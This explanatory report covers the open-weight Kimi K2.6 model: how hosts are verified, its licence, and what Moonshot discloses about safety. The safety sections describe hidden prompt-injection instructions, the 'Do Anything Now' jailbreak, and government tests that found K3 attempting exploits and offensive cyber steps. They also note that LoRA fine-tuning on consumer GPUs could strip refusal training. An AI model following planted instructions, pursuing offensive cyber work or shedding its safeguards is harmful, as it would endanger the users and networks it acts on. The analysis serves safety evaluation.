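The tool-call check uses an F1 score, which combines two measures of agreement with Moonshot's API. Suppose Moonshot's API calls a tool in 100 test conversations, and another host calls one in 81 of those and 9 others. Then 90% of the host's 90 conversations with tool calls match Moonshot's, and they cover 81% of Moonshot's 100, which gives an F1 of 0.85. The check also counts how many calls are correctly formatted. If 1% were malformed, a run as long as Moonshot's Zig project would contain about 40 failed calls.

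The AIME check asks 30 questions 32 times each, so chance should usually move the score by less than a point. This makes it good for detecting serious faults, but it only tests mathematics, so it can't show whether a host handles code or images badly. Running the complete set of tests took Moonshot about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, which most customers won't want to pay for. Moonshot promised a public leaderboard of hosts, which would spare them the expense.

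The verifier measures other hosts against Moonshot's own API, and Moonshot competes with those hosts. This conflict of interest is reduced because the tests are public and hosts can run them themselves. A good result still applies only to the day of the test, since a host can later change its software or compress the model.

Moonshot recommends its API for reproducing the K2.6 benchmark table, but even the API may not reproduce it exactly. Moonshot says the API enforces a top-p of 0.95, while most of the results in the table used 1.0.

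### The licence

Moonshot AI released the weights and the repository's code under a "Modified MIT License". The standard MIT licence lets people use, change and sell software as long as they keep the copyright notice. It also disclaims any warranty or liability.

Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) adds one condition. It applies to a commercial product or service that uses the model, or anything derived from it, and has either

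- more than 100 million monthly active users, or
- more than 20 million US dollars in monthly revenue.

Such a product must prominently display "Kimi K2" in its user interface. Moonshot doesn't charge a fee or require permission.

Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes the same paragraph from the licence that Moonshot introduced with K2 in July 2025. *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs* reports the same two thresholds for K2.6. The name that a company must display could differ, so a company near either threshold should still check the licence file in K2.6's repository.

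The thresholds seem to apply to the product, not the company, so a large retailer that uses K2.6 in a small app earning a million dollars a month wouldn't have to display the name. Unlike the licences of some other open-weight models, this one has no list of forbidden uses. A host can add its own terms, as NVIDIA does for its hosted copy.

### Open weights, but not the means to rebuild the model

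People can run K2.6's released weights, inspect them and train them further, but they can't rebuild the model or check what it learned from. Open-source software, in the usual sense, also includes the material needed to build it.

| Component | What Moonshot has released |
|---|---|
| Finished K2.6 weights | Yes, with the experts in INT4 |
| Code for running the model | Yes |
| Base model | K2's, but apparently not K2.6's |
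| Training data | No |
| Training code | Parts of K2's |

The European Open Source AI Index, which rates models on their openness, covers K2 and K2 Thinking. According to its entry, Moonshot published code for some parts of the training, such as the MuonClip optimizer, but not the whole process.

A base model is a model that hasn't yet been trained to follow instructions. Moonshot released one for K2, but the K2.6 model card doesn't mention one, and SemiAnalysis's overview mentions only K2's. Moonshot probably hasn't released a base model for K2.5 or K2.6. Without one, researchers can't separate what K2.6 learned in pre-training from what post-training added. K2's base model is a poor substitute because Moonshot trained it only on text.

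### What Moonshot discloses about safety

Moonshot claims in its announcement that K2.6 has "enhanced safety awareness during extended research tasks", but neither the announcement nor the model card gives a safety benchmark. Moonshot calls this one of several "measurable improvements" and then cites Claw Bench, its internal test for background agents. None of the test's five areas is safety, and the results Moonshot mentions are for completing tasks and calling tools accurately.

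It is unclear what "safety awareness" means here. It could mean that K2.6 refuses more harmful requests, ignores more of the malicious instructions hidden in web pages, or avoids running more destructive commands. Each needs its own test. To test the second, Moonshot could plant instructions in pages the agent has to read and count how often it follows them. Ignoring hidden instructions and avoiding destructive commands matter most for a model that the company promotes for running around the clock "without human oversight".

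Moonshot may have unpublished safety test results. China requires public AI systems to pass content security checks before release, according to an article on the site of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. But such checks wouldn't necessarily cover agents that delete files or help with cyberattacks.

### Outside safety tests

The same article describes one outside test of K2.6. Neo Research tried the "Do Anything Now" jailbreak, a prompt that tells a chatbot to play a character without rules. K2.6 and Qwen3.6-Max resisted it, but DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't. This is a very easy test because the prompt has been famous for years and developers can train against it, so K2.6's result is little evidence that it would resist newer attacks.

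In November 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated K2 Thinking, a model related to K2.6, and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. This result does not measure the model's safeguards.

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute did examine safeguards in a later evaluation of K3. They found that the safeguards didn't prevent K3 from attempting to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) or carry out offensive cyber operations. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best US models reached 28.5.

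K3 is a much stronger model, so K2.6 would probably get less far in such an attack. Moonshot released K3 only three months after K2.6, so K2.6 is probably not much stricter about refusing cyber work, but this is a guess.

Open weights also make it harder to tell what a safety test has measured. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested K3 in two setups. One used Moonshot's own service with reasoning on and its filter active. The other used the official weights at another host, with reasoning off and no such filter. This is better than testing only one service, since many people will use an unfiltered copy. But the setups also differ in host and reasoning mode, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the filter.

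### What downloadable weights change

The developer of a closed model can block a new jailbreak for all users, add filters, ban customers or withdraw the model. Moonshot can do all this on its own service, but it can't change or recall the copies of K2.6 that other people have downloaded. NVIDIA's page for K2.6 makes users responsible for adding guardrails before they deploy the model.

People with the weights can also remove the safeguards added in training. Moonshot's deployment guide explains how to fine-tune K2.6 on two consumer GPUs and about 2 TB of ordinary memory using LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The setup processes about 45 tokens per second, so a million tokens of examples would take a little over six hours. The same method could be used to teach K2.6 a hospital's record-keeping rules or to train it to stop refusing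 dangerous requests. A realistic safety evaluation of an open-weight model should therefore include a version that the testers have fine-tuned to be harmful.

Hardware is still an obstacle for casual users, but it is becoming less of one. Unsloth's two-bit version needs about 350 GB of memory, and anyone can rent a suitable server by the hour. Most people will use a hosting provider instead of running the model themselves, and providers can choose to filter requests.

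The same access allows research that would be impossible on a closed model. Outsiders examined the weights and worked out that Moonshot probably uses 15 of the 16 integer values. ISTA-DASLab's *Kimi K2.6 2Bit GSQ* applies a new compression method to K2.6's experts and reduces the model to about 2.13 bits per parameter. Safety researchers can measure what happens inside the network while it reasons, and change parts of it to see how its behaviour changes, whereas an ordinary API shows only the output.

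Laboratories with their own copy of the weights can also repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. Doubleword stopped serving K2.6 on 30 October 2026 and recommended GLM 5.3 instead. If K2.6 had been available only from Doubleword, nobody could have rerun experiments after that date to check earlier results.
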